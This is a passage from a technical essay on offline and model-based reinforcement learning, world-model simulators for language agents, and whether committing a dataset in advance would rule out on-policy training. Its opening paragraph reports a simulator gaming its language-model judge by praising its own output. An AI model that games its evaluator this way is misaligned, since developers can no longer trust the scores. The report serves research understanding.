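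In that last stage, another language model judged most predictions by comparing them with the real replies. The simulator learned to exploit this judge by adding praise for its own output, such as a statement that the operation had completed successfully. The Qwen Team responded by changing the judge's instructions and basing about a tenth of the reward on programs that check whether a prediction is right. Model exploitation can therefore occur while the simulator is training, before any agent trains in it.

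To train search agents, the Qwen Team had the simulator imitate a search engine in about 1,000 fictional worlds. Language models wrote a database of invented facts for each world, such as a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029. A database query then produced a correct answer, and a language model wrote a question to match it. The agent couldn't answer from memory because the facts didn't exist outside the simulation. The simulator made up the search results, but unlike in DreamGym and Simia, the correct answers came from a database.

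The agent then took WideSearch, a test that asks it to collect facts from the real web into a table. Its score for individual entries, which reflects both missing and wrong ones, rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the first 60 training steps, the period the Qwen Team compared.

The simulated search results were incomplete by design, so the agent trained on them learned to open more pages, from 2.5 per task to 4.0. For the agent trained with a live search engine, the number fell to 1.5, because the short results often contained enough information. Part of the simulation's advantage may therefore come from harder practice, which a developer could perhaps also create by altering a real search engine's results.

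For other software tools, such instructions made the difference between success and failure. The agent's scores on two benchmarks were:

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before simulated practice | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Simulator without control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulator with control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

The control instructions specify which errors the simulator should introduce, which results it should withhold and what the tools should contain at the end of a successful run. The prompts also include a summary, drawn from recorded runs, of hidden facts about the real software, such as database contents and permissions. The Qwen Team think the result without instructions was poor because the simulator had too little information to give faithful replies.

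### Simulated websites and computer screens

Other systems apply the method to websites and computer screens. *WebWorld* (2026) describes a simulator trained on more than a million real web runs and intended to cover the open web instead of a few benchmark sites. Simulators of graphical interfaces have to predict what the screen will look like. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, Code2World does this by writing the next screen as HTML that a browser can display, while CUWM first describes the change in words and then generates an image. These restrictions, according to the survey, give more stable rollouts than letting a language model write freely.

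Some systems also use new real experience. *DynaWeb* (2026) trains web agents on a mixture of imagined and real runs and describes the method as online, on-policy reinforcement learning. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a frozen language model to predict the results of machine-learning experiments that another model proposes. The researchers run a few of the highest-rated proposals and add the results to the records that the predictor reads. The predictor's later predictions therefore depend on what the current policy proposed and how those experiments turned out, even though its weights never change.

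### How accurate are the simulators?

The most detailed measurements come from the Qwen Team's own benchmark, which compares 2,170 predicted replies with the replies of real software. A language model scores each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The best simulator, the larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld, averaged 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five criteria. Web search was the hardest domain because its results depend on facts that change constantly, and the best score there was 37.8.

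Each of these predictions starts from a real history, so the scores don't show how errors build up when the simulator continues from its own replies. *From Word to World* (2025) tested longer rollouts in five text environments and found that well-trained simulators could track the state. But *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a recurring problem it calls hallucination drift, which is the text version of distribution shift. When an agent explores states that the simulator never saw in training, the simulator's replies move further from those of any real environment.

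A small error in the predicted text can also ruin a task. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes a predicted shop page that is nearly all correct but omits the product the agent needs. The page would score highly on word overlap, even though the agent can no longer succeed. The paper recommends checking whether the agent would make the same decision on the predicted page as on the real one.

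The simulator may also describe a change correctly but then lose track of it. A simulated terminal could report deleting a file and then list it a few commands later. *GlobeBench* (2026), another benchmark for simulators, notes that *EnvSimBench* (2026) scores a reply's text separately from the change in the environment's state. *EnvSimBench* checks both against software that actually runs, and warns that an agent trained on false replies may be optimizing a false reward.

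The Qwen Team trained the same agent with two different simulators in 4,000 environments based on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that handles email, files and scheduling. With Qwen-AgentWorld as the simulator, the agent's scores on two benchmarks rose from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. With Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model that had scored 50.8 for accuracy, the first score rose only to 66.7 and the second barely changed, at 47.8. This suggests that simulator accuracy matters, but a comparison of two simulators can't show how much accuracy is enough.

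In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues removed the written reasoning from DreamGym's simulator. GPT-4o judged 100 sampled runs and found more factual errors and less informative states. The agent's success rate fell from 63.9% to 55.8% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena. GPT-4o judged the runs without comparing them with real replies, so its scores don't measure how far the predictions were from those replies.

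Chen and colleagues also prove that the agent's real improvement is at least its estimated improvement in the simulator, minus a penalty for how much the policy changes and another for the simulator's errors. The error penalty is twice MOReL's model-error term B plus an amount for reward errors, so it is just as hard to make small. Yet an agent that earns a single reward of 1 at the end of a task can't improve by more than 1. They did not measure the errors that the bound depends on.

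### What counts as the fixed dataset?

For a robot, the fixed dataset is mainly the log. A language agent's simulator draws on logged interactions and also on everything its underlying language model learned before. The main systems combine these sources differently:

| System | Logged interactions | Pretrained models that shape the practice | New real interaction while the agent practises |
|---|---|---|---|
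| DreamGym | 3,600 to 5,200 runs per benchmark | Llama 3.1 as simulator, a stronger model to explain the log | None, or 5,000 steps in one version |
| Simia on OfficeBench | Runs of 76 tasks | o4-mini as simulator and judge | None |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | More than 10 million runs | Qwen models as simulator, other models to create tasks | None |

Simia used a tiny dataset if only logged interactions count. But o4-mini's own training, not the 76 tasks, taught it what an email program does and why a meeting shouldn't overlap with lunch. OpenAI has not published that training data, so a developer who uses such a model can't list what it learned from.

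*ZeroSearch* (2025) depends on pretrained knowledge in a similar way. It replaces the search engine with a language model whose weights stay fixed while the agent trains. The simulator can therefore return information that appears in no search log, as long as it learned that information earlier. The simulator's training data is fixed in the sense that nothing new is added, though it may be impossible to identify which part is relevant.

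The pretraining data may also include the results of earlier reinforcement learning. The Qwen Team trained its simulator partly on runs it had accumulated while developing other agents. Other recorded runs came from Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro solving tasks with real tools. These data were fixed before the new agent practiced, but they contain the behavior of highly trained agents, much as D4RL's datasets contain the experience of agents that learned online.

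Prompts are another input, since the control instructions in the Qwen experiments improved the agent's results without changing the simulator's weights. Some contained details from recorded runs, and others described errors the developers wanted the agent to face. A full account of the fixed data would therefore include the logs, the pretrained models and their training data, and the simulator's instructions.

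### How far do these results reach?

Pretrained knowledge matters most when there are few logs. Chen and colleagues compared their Llama simulator with WebDreamer, a model that already had specialized training on websites. With little logged data, agents trained in WebDreamer did better on WebArena, with a success rate of about 13%, but the advantage disappeared as the logged data grew. A small network trained only on a robot's log has no pretrained knowledge. Video models for robot arms are more comparable to these web simulators because they often start from large public collections of recordings.

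General knowledge can also carry over between kinds of software. When the Qwen Team applied the final stage of simulator training to terminal data alone, accuracy on web search rose from 20.2 to 32.0. The agents' skills transferred less widely. In Chen and colleagues' tests, practice on one set of web tasks helped with another, but performance dropped sharply when agents moved from web tasks to ALFWorld's household tasks.

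The agents had also learned much of what they needed before practising, including how to read pages, follow instructions and call tools. Dreamer 4's policy could likewise already play Minecraft before it practised in imagination. Simulated practice helped less when an agent started at a higher level. On WideSearch, it added 16.3 points for a 35-billion-parameter agent that began at 34.0, but only 3.9 points for a 397-billion-parameter agent that began at 70.1.

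## How much does a fixed dataset limit what the policy can learn?

A fixed dataset limits what a developer can find out about the environment, but it doesn't by itself determine the policy's goal or how long the policy can practise in a world model. For example, a warehouse owner with an old log of deliveries can change the reward so that a robot saves battery charge instead of time, then run as many imagined trips as the available computing power allows. But if no driver ever entered a certain corridor, the log may contain nothing about where that corridor leads.

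The data can also affect the objective the policy is trained on. Methods such as MOPO and MOReL penalize a policy for going where the model is unreliable, and a strong penalty can keep the policy close to the recorded behavior even when different behavior would earn more reward.

### Practice adds behavior but no observations

An imagined rollout depends only on the logged data, the developer's choices and some random numbers. Suppose a robot would have recorded the same data in either of two warehouses, but a right turn it never tried leads to a passage in one and a dead end in the other. With the same choices and random numbers, training would produce the same world model and policy for both. Generating more rollouts can't reveal which warehouse the robot is in, though trying the right turn once would.

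A policy trained inside the world model can still learn behavior that appears nowhere in the dataset. The rules of chess are quick to learn and determine the best move in every position, but finding that move takes a lot of calculation. Similarly, recordings of a running robot may be enough to predict how its legs push against the ground. The policy can then find a sequence of pushes that makes the robot jump by trying them in the model, without any new recordings.

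Policy search inside a world model only works where the model's predictions are accurate. For example, Dreamer 4's world model made poor predictions for a part of Minecraft that was missing from its training videos.

### A corridor that no algorithm can learn

Kidambi and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can overcome certain gaps in a dataset. With γ = 0.99, their example is equivalent to a robot moving along a warehouse corridor with 47 junctions. The robot has three actions at each junction, and only one of them leads to the next junction. It earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays at the far end. Some trips start at the near end and the others at the far end.

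The log contains only three transitions:

- The robot moves from the first junction to the second.
- It moves back from the second junction to the first.
- It stays at the far end and earns the reward.

This log shows that the far end is worth reaching, but not which action leads onward from the second junction or any later one. A corridor with the untried actions swapped would produce the same log. An algorithm would therefore learn the same policy for both corridors, and that policy would do badly in at least one of them.

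A robot that knew the way would arrive after 46 steps and earn a return of 0.99⁴⁶/0.01, or about 63. In the worst case, a robot that learned from the log would need at least 10,000 steps on average, even with a bigger network, a different penalty or more practice. Discounting would then reduce its return to almost zero.

The general result uses ε for the share of the optimal policy's time, with later steps counting for less, that it spends on state-action pairs missing from the data. For γ of at least 0.95 and small values of ε, there is an environment in which every offline algorithm falls short of the optimal policy by at least

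R/(4(1 − γ)²) × ε/ln(1/(1 − γ))

R is again the largest possible size of a reward. The published proof understates ε, by a factor of about 8 when γ = 0.99, so the formula is a more reliable guide to how the loss grows than to its exact size. MOReL's guarantee also grows with ε/(1 − γ)². No offline algorithm can have a better worst-case guarantee, apart from constant factors and the logarithm.

The corridor is a worst case because nothing about one junction helps predict another. If a green lamp marked the way forward at every junction and the log covered enough of them, a model could learn the pattern and apply it to the others. Kidambi and colleagues' upper bound allows for this by counting only the pairs that the detector labels unknown, which can be far fewer than the pairs missing from the log.

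### Early gaps cost more than late ones

MOReL's upper bound on the shortfall combines training error, sampling error and H, the reward lost to unknown actions. More training in the model can reduce the training error, and more recorded trips of the same kind can reduce the sampling error. The developer can reduce H only with a model that generalizes better or with different data.

H is largest when the unknown actions come early. An unrecorded door at the dock could keep the robot from reaching anything beyond it, while an unrecorded aisle that it would enter only late in a long shift matters much less.

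A bound based on the number of steps before the first unknown action can be much tighter than one based on the share of time spent on unknown actions. Suppose the optimal policy takes its first unknown action after 500 steps and only unknown actions from then on. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, H is about 1.3. The bound based on the share of time is 131, which is useless because no return can exceed 100.

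H disappears for the behavior policy once the dataset is large enough, because the data contains all of that policy's actions. With enough data and a good enough training algorithm, MOReL should therefore do at least as well as the behavior policy.

### The same algorithm with different data

Kidambi and colleagues also tested how much the data matters in practice. For each simulated robot, they trained MOReL on two datasets of the same size, one collected by an untrained random policy and the other by a partly trained policy. The table shows the average return over five seeds.

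| Robot | Random policy's data | Partly trained policy's data |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,354 ± 443 | 3,642 ± 54 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,698 ± 230 | 6,028 ± 192 |
| Walker2d | 1,290 ± 325 | 3,709 ± 159 |
| Ant | 1,001 ± 3 | 3,663 ± 247 |

Data from the partly trained policy led to a much higher return on every robot than data from the random policy, even though both datasets had about a million steps. Hopper soon falls over under a random policy, so the random dataset contains little about how the robot moves at speed.

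However, a learned policy could outperform the policy that collected its data. The partly trained Hopper policy had a return of about 1,000, but MOReL reached 3,642 with that policy's data. MOReL also reached 2,354 with the random policy's data, so even random movements contained enough information to learn to hop better than the partly trained policy.

### New goals for old recordings

MOPO's tests on jumping and angled running show more directly that the recordings don't fix the goal. Yu and colleagues trained a SAC agent online for a million steps to make HalfCheetah run forward, with a reward for speeds up to 3. They saved all of the agent's experience and recalculated the reward for every step, adding

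15 × (current height − starting height)

Rising by 0.2 units therefore earned as much as running at the maximum rewarded speed. The recorded movements stayed the same.

The best recorded episode scored 1,808.6 under the new reward, while MOPO averaged 4,016.6 over six seeds, with a spread of 144. The learned policy jumped in ways that the recorded robot had not, so MOPO must have used the recordings to predict the results of new movements.

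Without the uncertainty penalty, the average return in this test fell to −980.8 with a spread of 5,625, so some runs probably did well while others failed badly. When Yu and colleagues based the penalty on the model's true error, which they could measure in the simulator, the return was 3,818.6. MOPO's estimate of the error was therefore good enough for this task.

When Ant had to run at a 30-degree angle, MOPO averaged 2,530.9, compared with 2,311.9 for the best episode in the dataset. The model-free method BRAC-v averaged 2,333, although Yu and colleagues state that model-free methods can't outperform the best recorded episode. BRAC-v's lead of 21 points is much smaller than its spread of 139 over three seeds, so it isn't clear evidence against their claim.

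The angled task is also less of a departure from the recordings than it sounds. A robot running straight ahead still gets credit for cos 30°, or 87%, of its speed. Yu and colleagues tried larger angles, where running straight ahead counts for less:

| Angle | Credit for running straight ahead | Average recorded episode | Best recorded episode | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 87% | 867 | 2,312 | 2,531 ± 137 |
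| 45° | 71% | 1,106 | 3,169 | 2,571 ± 598 |
| 60° | 50% | 847 | 1,954 | 841 ± 1,104 |
| 90° | 0% | −902 | 839 | −503 ± 803 |

At 60 degrees, MOPO did no better than the average recorded episode, and at 90 degrees its return was negative. The recordings probably differed between angles, since the best recorded return is higher at 45 degrees than at 30 or 60, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the angle. Still, the decline fits Yu and colleagues' explanation that MOPO can't generalize to tasks that require states far outside the data.

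For both tasks, Yu and colleagues used random actions in the imagined rollouts instead of the policy's own. This worked better, perhaps because random actions reached more unfamiliar states. SAC, an off-policy algorithm, then learned from these rollouts, so the training was not on-policy even inside the model. The tests show that a policy can learn new behavior inside a model learned from old data, but they don't show that the rollouts must use the policy's own actions.

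### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Changing the rewards in a fixed dataset doesn't always change what a policy learns from it. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. Offline algorithms still often learned to do the original task, and sometimes did it better than with the true rewards.

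MOReL's pessimistic MDP illustrates how this could happen. Suppose every reward in the log is 0. A policy that stays within known territory has a return of 0, while one that enters HALT has a return of about −37 if it does so after 100 steps and about −0.7 after 500. Training favors the policy that avoids HALT for longest, even though the logged rewards don't distinguish good actions from bad ones. If the recordings stop just before the robot falls, falling leads into unknown territory, so the policy learns to stay upright.

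Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. It produces useful behavior only if the data is biased toward it. They illustrate both conditions with a small grid where an agent must reach a key without touching lava. The dataset has 100 identical episodes that reach the key and 400 that touch the lava. An episode ends when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely.

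Behavior cloning copies the most common route, which leads into the lava, and gets a return of −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic algorithm that stores a separate value for each state and time step, gets the best possible return, 0.92, with the true rewards and with all three kinds of wrong rewards. The recordings contain no actions after the agent touches the lava, so PEVI assigns the lowest possible value to what follows. Only the route to the key stays within the recorded states for the whole episode.

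### Why staying within the data can be enough

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximizing the return given by the reward labels while staying within the recorded states and actions. Wrong reward labels can affect only the choice among policies that meet this constraint.

If every policy that stays within the data is good, the reward labels hardly matter. The extreme case is data from an optimal policy that always takes the same action in each state, because the only way to stay within that data is to follow the same policy. Data from less skilled policies can also have a helpful bias if bad episodes end early and good ones continue. An algorithm that avoids going beyond the recorded data then favors the good episodes because their recordings last longer.

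The proof assumes that the data covers everything the optimal policy does, which isn't true in Kidambi and colleagues' corridor. A survival instinct can make up for a wrong reward but not for a route that is missing from the data.

### Where wrong rewards worked

The experiments covered 15 D4RL datasets and five model-free algorithms, including CQL. On the medium Hopper data, recorded episodes lasted 457 steps on average. ATAC, an algorithm with provable pessimism, kept the robot upright for 808 of a possible 1,000 steps when trained with the true reward, and for at least 997 with each of the wrong rewards.

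However, besides changing the rewards in the Hopper and Walker2d data, Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which the robot falls, because an algorithm could otherwise treat falling as a way to stay within the data. Removing these transitions gives the algorithm information about the goal.

On the random Hopper data, removing the falls explains much of the improvement. ATAC scored 5.6 with the original data and 18.8 with the true rewards and no falls. It scored 22.6 with zero rewards and no falls, and negated rewards gave the highest score, 30.5. The result is still surprising, but the wrong rewards alone don't explain it.

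HalfCheetah gives a cleaner comparison because its episodes always last 1,000 steps, so there were no falls to remove. These are CQL's average scores over ten seeds:

| HalfCheetah data | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.7 | 1.0 | −1.4 | −5.4 |
| Medium | 57.2 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
| Medium-replay | 48.2 | 34.2 | 33.1 | 32.4 |
| Medium-expert | 75.2 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |

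With random data, the policy ran forward only when the reward favored doing so. The medium data came from a single policy that could already run, and CQL still scored 42.7 on it with a negated reward, about 14 points less than with the true reward.

The medium-expert data combines two levels of skill. With the negated reward, CQL scored almost the same on it as on the medium data, which suggests that the policy copied the less skilled behavior. It didn't learn to run backwards, although the reward favored that. The reward affected which recorded behavior the policy followed, while pessimism discouraged it from finding a new one.

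Li and colleagues report a similar pattern for the medium-replay data from Hopper and Walker2d. This data comes from an agent that was still learning, so it contains many ways of moving without falling. A policy can therefore stay within the data without learning the best way to move, and training with the wrong rewards generally led to worse policies. They conclude that diverse data can be harmful when a developer lacks a good reward.

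### Other ways that data can specify the goal

Li and colleagues also tested 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. ATAC and a similar algorithm, PSPI, generally did at least as well as behavior cloning when trained with wrong rewards. CQL was less consistent. Negating the reward raised its success rate at pressing a button from 88% to 94%, but lowered its success rate at opening a door from 82% to 0%.

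Meta-World episodes normally run for 500 steps. Li and colleagues ended the successful ones when the robot reached its goal and marked those endings in the data. Training treats a marked success as a state that the robot can stay in forever, whereas a failed episode runs out of recorded steps. The marks therefore give the algorithm information about which episodes succeeded, even when the rewards are wrong.

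A developer can use the same effect deliberately. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe transition from 16 datasets and trained ATAC on the rest without any other safety rule. Its policies stayed within the safety limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialized safety algorithm on each task. But on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, ATAC's safety cost was about three to six times the limit.

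In the wrong-reward tests, the policies never trained on the true reward, but the researchers used it to choose how pessimistic the training should be. For most of the algorithms, they tried up to four settings for each dataset and kind of reward, and kept the one with the best real score.

### Do MOPO and MOReL have a survival instinct?

Li and colleagues analyzed altered versions of MOReL and MOPO and concluded that both have a survival instinct if they are pessimistic enough. They didn't run experiments on any model-based methods.

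Unlike the original, this version of MOReL also learns the reward function from the data. A state-action pair counts as known only if all the models that fit the data well predict nearly the same reward and next state for it. If a pair is missing from the data, one such model can predict a positive reward and another a negative one, so the pair always counts as unknown.

This makes the altered MOReL stricter than the original, which can treat an unrecorded pair as known if its models generalize well. The altered version ends a rollout at every unrecorded pair, even when the next state is easy to predict. This strengthens its survival instinct but removes its ability to plan through unrecorded situations, a main advantage of using a world model.

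The proof for this version also gives an upper bound on the error that shrinks to 0 as the dataset grows, if the data covers the comparison policy. The bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the dataset's size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

Li and colleagues outline an argument for MOPO but omit the proof. Their result requires the penalty outside the data to be about as large as the highest possible return, which is 100 when R = 1 and γ = 0.99. The penalty in MOPO's code has no such minimum. It can be small for an unrecorded action, and it has to be for the policy to learn to jump from recordings of running. The theory therefore doesn't show that MOPO, as Yu and colleagues used it, would learn good behavior from wrong rewards.

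### When the data outweighs the reward

What the policy learns depends on the data's coverage and the strength of the pessimism. Suppose a coding mistake changes the warehouse robot's reward for a delivery from 1 to −1. Every recorded trip ends in a delivery after 15 steps, which now gives a return of −0.86. The robot could avoid this loss by standing still forever, but no driver left it idle in the data, so standing still brings an uncertainty penalty at every step.

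| Penalty per idle step | Return from standing still | Return from delivering | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −0.5 | −0.86 | To stand still |
| 0.05 | −5 | −0.86 | To deliver |

With the larger penalty, the robot still makes deliveries because the penalty for standing still outweighs the gain in reward. But if the log also contained many long idle periods, the model would predict them well and the penalty would be close to 0. The robot would then maximize its reward by standing still.

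Strong pessimism can also keep a policy from responding to a correct reward. If the owner starts to reward deliveries from an aisle that no driver visited, a policy with a large penalty may ignore that aisle, much as the penalized policy in Ni and colleagues' test ignored the unfamiliar slot machine. Li and colleagues warn that training can likewise preserve social biases in the data that are hard to correct by changing the rewards.

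MOPO's jumping result fits this account. Its data was varied because it contained everything an agent did over a million steps of training. HalfCheetah's episodes all have the same length, so survival time carried no information about the goal. The penalty was also mild enough to let the policy depart from the recorded behavior. Under these conditions, the reward should strongly influence the policy.

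On HalfCheetah with the true reward, CQL did best with the weakest of the four levels of pessimism on the random, medium and medium-replay data. With the negated reward, it did best with the strongest level on every HalfCheetah dataset. The right amount of pessimism therefore depends partly on how far the developer can trust the reward.

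## Does committing the real dataset before training exclude on-policy optimization?

No. If a developer fixes its real data before training, the agent can't learn from new experience in the real environment, but it can still learn from its own behavior inside a world model. This is an inference from how the methods work, because the rule is hypothetical.

### What the rule would require

Under the rule, a developer would have to fix all the real data for a training run before the run begins, and could not collect more until it ends. The developer could support its claim to have done this by publishing a dataset commitment. For example, the warehouse owner could publish a hash of the delivery log, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single entry. The hash doesn't reveal the log, but an inspector who later receives the log can check that it matches the hash.

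The rule would exclude Dreamer 3, which kept playing Minecraft while it trained, and the robot methods that retrain a world model on the improved policy's real attempts. It would allow MOPO, MOReL and Dreamer 4. It would also keep partly trained agents away from real equipment, one of the reasons Hafner and colleagues give for training offline. They note that training a physical robot online requires keeping it safe, resetting the scene after each attempt and supplying rewards in real time.

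Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a broader system that would let governments check how developers train large neural networks. Each developer would keep a training transcript containing the data, the settings (including the random seed) and the weights saved during training. An inspector could check settings such as the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning. Shavit lists this share separately from the properties of the data, and a dataset commitment would not reveal it.

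### The argument in five steps

1. The developer commits to a dataset, which then stays fixed.
2. The developer trains a world model on it, so the model depends only on the dataset, the training code and random numbers.
3. The current policy acts in the world model and produces imagined rollouts.
4. A learning algorithm updates the policy on those rollouts, and the new policy produces the next ones.
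5. Nothing in this loop adds to the dataset, so the developer never breaks the commitment.

A fixed dataset can still contain the results of earlier on-policy training. A developer could train a robot online, commit the resulting log and only then begin the run that the rule covers. If the rule doesn't cover the policy's starting weights, the developer could even begin that run with the weights learned online. The rule would then affect only the timing of the real on-policy training.

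The second step is too simple, because world models often depend on more than the committed data. A language agent's simulator draws on everything its language model learned earlier. Even Dreamer 4's image compressor is trained partly with LPIPS, which uses a network trained on other images to measure how similar two images look. Kidambi and colleagues assume that the reward function is known, so it doesn't have to come from the log either. The rule still fails, because each of these additions helps the developer build a model without collecting new real data.

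The world model can also change while the policy trains. RAMBO adjusts its model to lower the policy's return, so the model depends on the policy as well as the fixed data. Hafner and colleagues normally freeze Dreamer 4's main network during imagination training, but they report small gains from updating it too. In both cases, the policy learns only from the fixed data and the model, so the changes add no information about the real environment.

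The policy doesn't have to generate its own training data, and in MOPO's jumping and angled-running tests the actions were random. A fixed dataset doesn't require that, however. MOPO's general procedure is to run any reinforcement learning algorithm in the penalized model until it converges. For MOReL, Kidambi and colleagues list policy optimization as one of several ways to find a good policy in the pessimistic MDP. Both frameworks therefore accept an on-policy algorithm.

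The last step holds because the commitment covers only real data. A developer could even comply with an empty dataset by training a policy in a hand-written physics simulator. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025), an earlier version of the RWM-U paper, describes such simulators as a common alternative to training on real robots. A rule that fixed every training example in advance would exclude imagined rollouts too, because a later policy's rollouts can't exist before that policy does.

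### Data and algorithms can each be on-policy

An on-policy algorithm needs data from the current policy, but an off-policy algorithm can also use that data. In the usual version of MOPO, the current policy chooses every action in each new rollout, and SAC, an off-policy algorithm, learns from both new and earlier rollouts.

The table compares four model-based methods with CQL, a model-free one.

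| Method | Who acts in the policy's training data | Where the data come from | On-policy algorithm? | What the commitment fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | The current policy and earlier versions, plus the behavior policy in 5% of each batch | World model and log | No, SAC | The log, including the rollouts' starting states |
| MOReL | The current policy | Pessimistic MDP built from the log | Yes, natural policy gradient | The log, but not the reward function |
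| RWM-U | The current policy | World model | Yes, PPO | The recorded walks, but not the reward formula |
| Dreamer 4 | The current policy | World model | Yes, as used with PMPO | The video, the players' actions and the event labels |
| CQL | The behavior policy | Log | No | Every transition the policy learns from |

Dreamer 4 counts as offline even though it performs what Hafner and colleagues call "on-policy reinforcement learning inside of the world model". A regulator who asked only whether the method was offline would correctly be told yes, but would not learn about the on-policy training.

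Even an on-policy algorithm can tolerate a small mismatch between the policy and its data. RWM-U's PPO makes 20 updates on each batch of imagined steps, because it goes through the batch five times in four parts. After the first update, the policy is no longer exactly the one that produced the batch. Researchers still call the method on-policy because PPO limits how far the policy can move before the next batch.

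CQL is the only method in the table that trains its policy entirely on the committed data. It can still optimize the policy, because the policy generates actions in the recorded states and the value network estimates their value, including for actions that nobody took. Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026), in *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models*, contrast this with IQL, a model-free method that avoids evaluating actions outside the data. Neither method predicts where an untried action leads, so neither can train the policy on the results of new action sequences.

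### How much practice the rule allows

Dreamer 4's dataset contains 2,541 hours of play at 20 frames per second:

2,541 × 3,600 × 20 = 182,952,000 frames

The commitment would fix these 183 million recorded frames but would not limit the number of imagined frames. The world model generates 21.4 frames per second on one graphics processor, so 1,000 processors could generate another 183 million frames in about 2.4 hours. The developer could repeat this as often as it could afford the computing time.

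Li and colleagues list settings for their walking robot that show a similar imbalance, with up to about 170 imagined steps for each of the 6 million recorded transitions. The hour of data from the real robot contained only 180,000 transitions. Training a policy on that hour alone, with the same total number of imagined steps, would require about 5,700 imagined steps for each real transition.

Extensive practice in imagined rollouts doesn't make up for information missing from the real data. Li and colleagues report that training on the real data alone gave reasonable performance but was not fully stable. The recordings didn't show when the robot's knees and feet touched something, and the reward formula depends on those contacts. This made the imagined rewards less accurate, and more rollouts would have repeated the same kind of error.

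Gaps in the logged data, errors in the world model and uncertainty penalties all limit what the policy can learn, however long it trains.

These limits come from the data and the developer's choices, and the rule doesn't enforce them. A developer can set the uncertainty penalty to zero and keep training. The resulting policy may fail outside the model, but the commitment would still permit the training run. A regulator can expect poor data to make success less likely, but can't rely on it to stop a developer from optimizing a policy.

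### Choosing a policy with real trials

A developer can get new information from the real environment without adding any transitions to the dataset, by testing several trained policies there and keeping the best one. The test results are on-policy because each one measures how a candidate policy behaves. A commitment that covered only the data used to update the weights would not include these results.

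Published offline results often depend on this kind of selection, with a simulator used in place of the real environment. For most datasets, Yu and colleagues chose among four combinations of settings with three seeds each, for a total of 12 trained policies per dataset. Their D4RL scores come from the policy at the last iteration, so they didn't also select the best point to stop training.

Kidambi and colleagues used the same settings for every seed, whereas they say that earlier researchers tuned the settings separately for each one. Tuning each seed separately gives real performance more influence over the final policy. But test scores still influence the policy if researchers use them to choose even one shared setting.

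Selection can considerably improve the final policy. Suppose the warehouse owner trains 20 policies on the same log, and their real success rates have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A policy chosen at random would average 60%. If the owner instead tests each policy on 30 real trips and keeps the one with the most deliveries, its true success rate will average about 74%. The owner has used 600 real trips to gain 14 percentage points without changing the committed log.

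Lu and colleagues improved MOPO in a similar way when they searched for the best settings on each dataset in the simulator.

One choice among 20 policies carries at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits of information. This is tiny compared with what the log contains, but it reflects how the new policies perform in the real warehouse, which the log doesn't record. The owner could also make 20 slightly altered copies of the winning policy, test them and keep the best again. Repeating this would amount to an evolutionary algorithm, like the one Ha and Schmidhuber used to train their Doom agent, but with real trials in place of imagined games. The policy would then improve through on-policy optimization in the real environment while the dataset stayed fixed.

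A developer who wanted to avoid real trials could compare policies inside the world model. Kidambi and colleagues suggest comparing their returns in MOReL's pessimistic MDP, because those returns closely followed real ones. But this works only if the model is pessimistic enough. In tests by Li and colleagues, policies trained with too small a penalty also earned high imagined rewards, so a developer who relied on those rewards could easily have chosen a policy that falls over. To exclude real on-policy feedback, the rule would have to treat the results of real trials as new data, and developers who complied would probably get worse policies.

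### A new commitment for every run

A developer could follow the rule in every training run and still learn from its policy's real behavior over several runs. The warehouse owner could train a policy, put the robot to work for a week, commit the new log and train again. Each run would use only data fixed in advance, but the new log would record the latest policy's actions.

This kind of alternation kept improving the policy in Zhu and colleagues' simulated block-stacking task. If the rule applied separately to each run, a developer could make a new commitment before each round.

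The robot would get feedback more slowly with weekly rounds than in ordinary online learning, but with hourly rounds the difference would be small, and the rule would add little more than a pause to compute a hash. To prevent developers from approximating online learning this way, the rule would have to cover the whole series of runs. It would then also affect ordinary product updates, because a company that operates robots collects their logs anyway and may want to use them to fix faults.

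### Planning at run time

A world model can also help an agent choose actions without policy training. In model predictive control, the agent observes its current state and uses the model to compare possible sequences of actions. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. This optimization happens while the agent is acting, so a rule that covers only training doesn't apply to it.

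Suppose the warehouse robot looks three steps ahead at the junction and expects no delivery in that time. A value network rates the end of the left route at 0.80 and the end of the right route at 0.10. With γ = 0.99, the left route scores 0.99³ × 0.80 ≈ 0.78 and the right route scores 0.99³ × 0.10 ≈ 0.10, so the robot turns left. It doesn't need a trained policy to make this choice, though the value network must be trained beforehand.

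Deb and colleagues combine planning with policy training. They first use a fixed dataset to train a policy, a value network and a world model that predicts the next state and the reward. When the agent reaches a real state, it runs through these steps:

1. The current policy produces several short imagined rollouts from that state.
2. The algorithm adds up the predicted rewards in each rollout, plus a value estimate for the last state.
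3. It calculates how a small change in each of the policy's weights would affect the average total, and adjusts the weights to raise it.
4. After one or more of these updates, the agent carries out the policy's next action and observes the new state.

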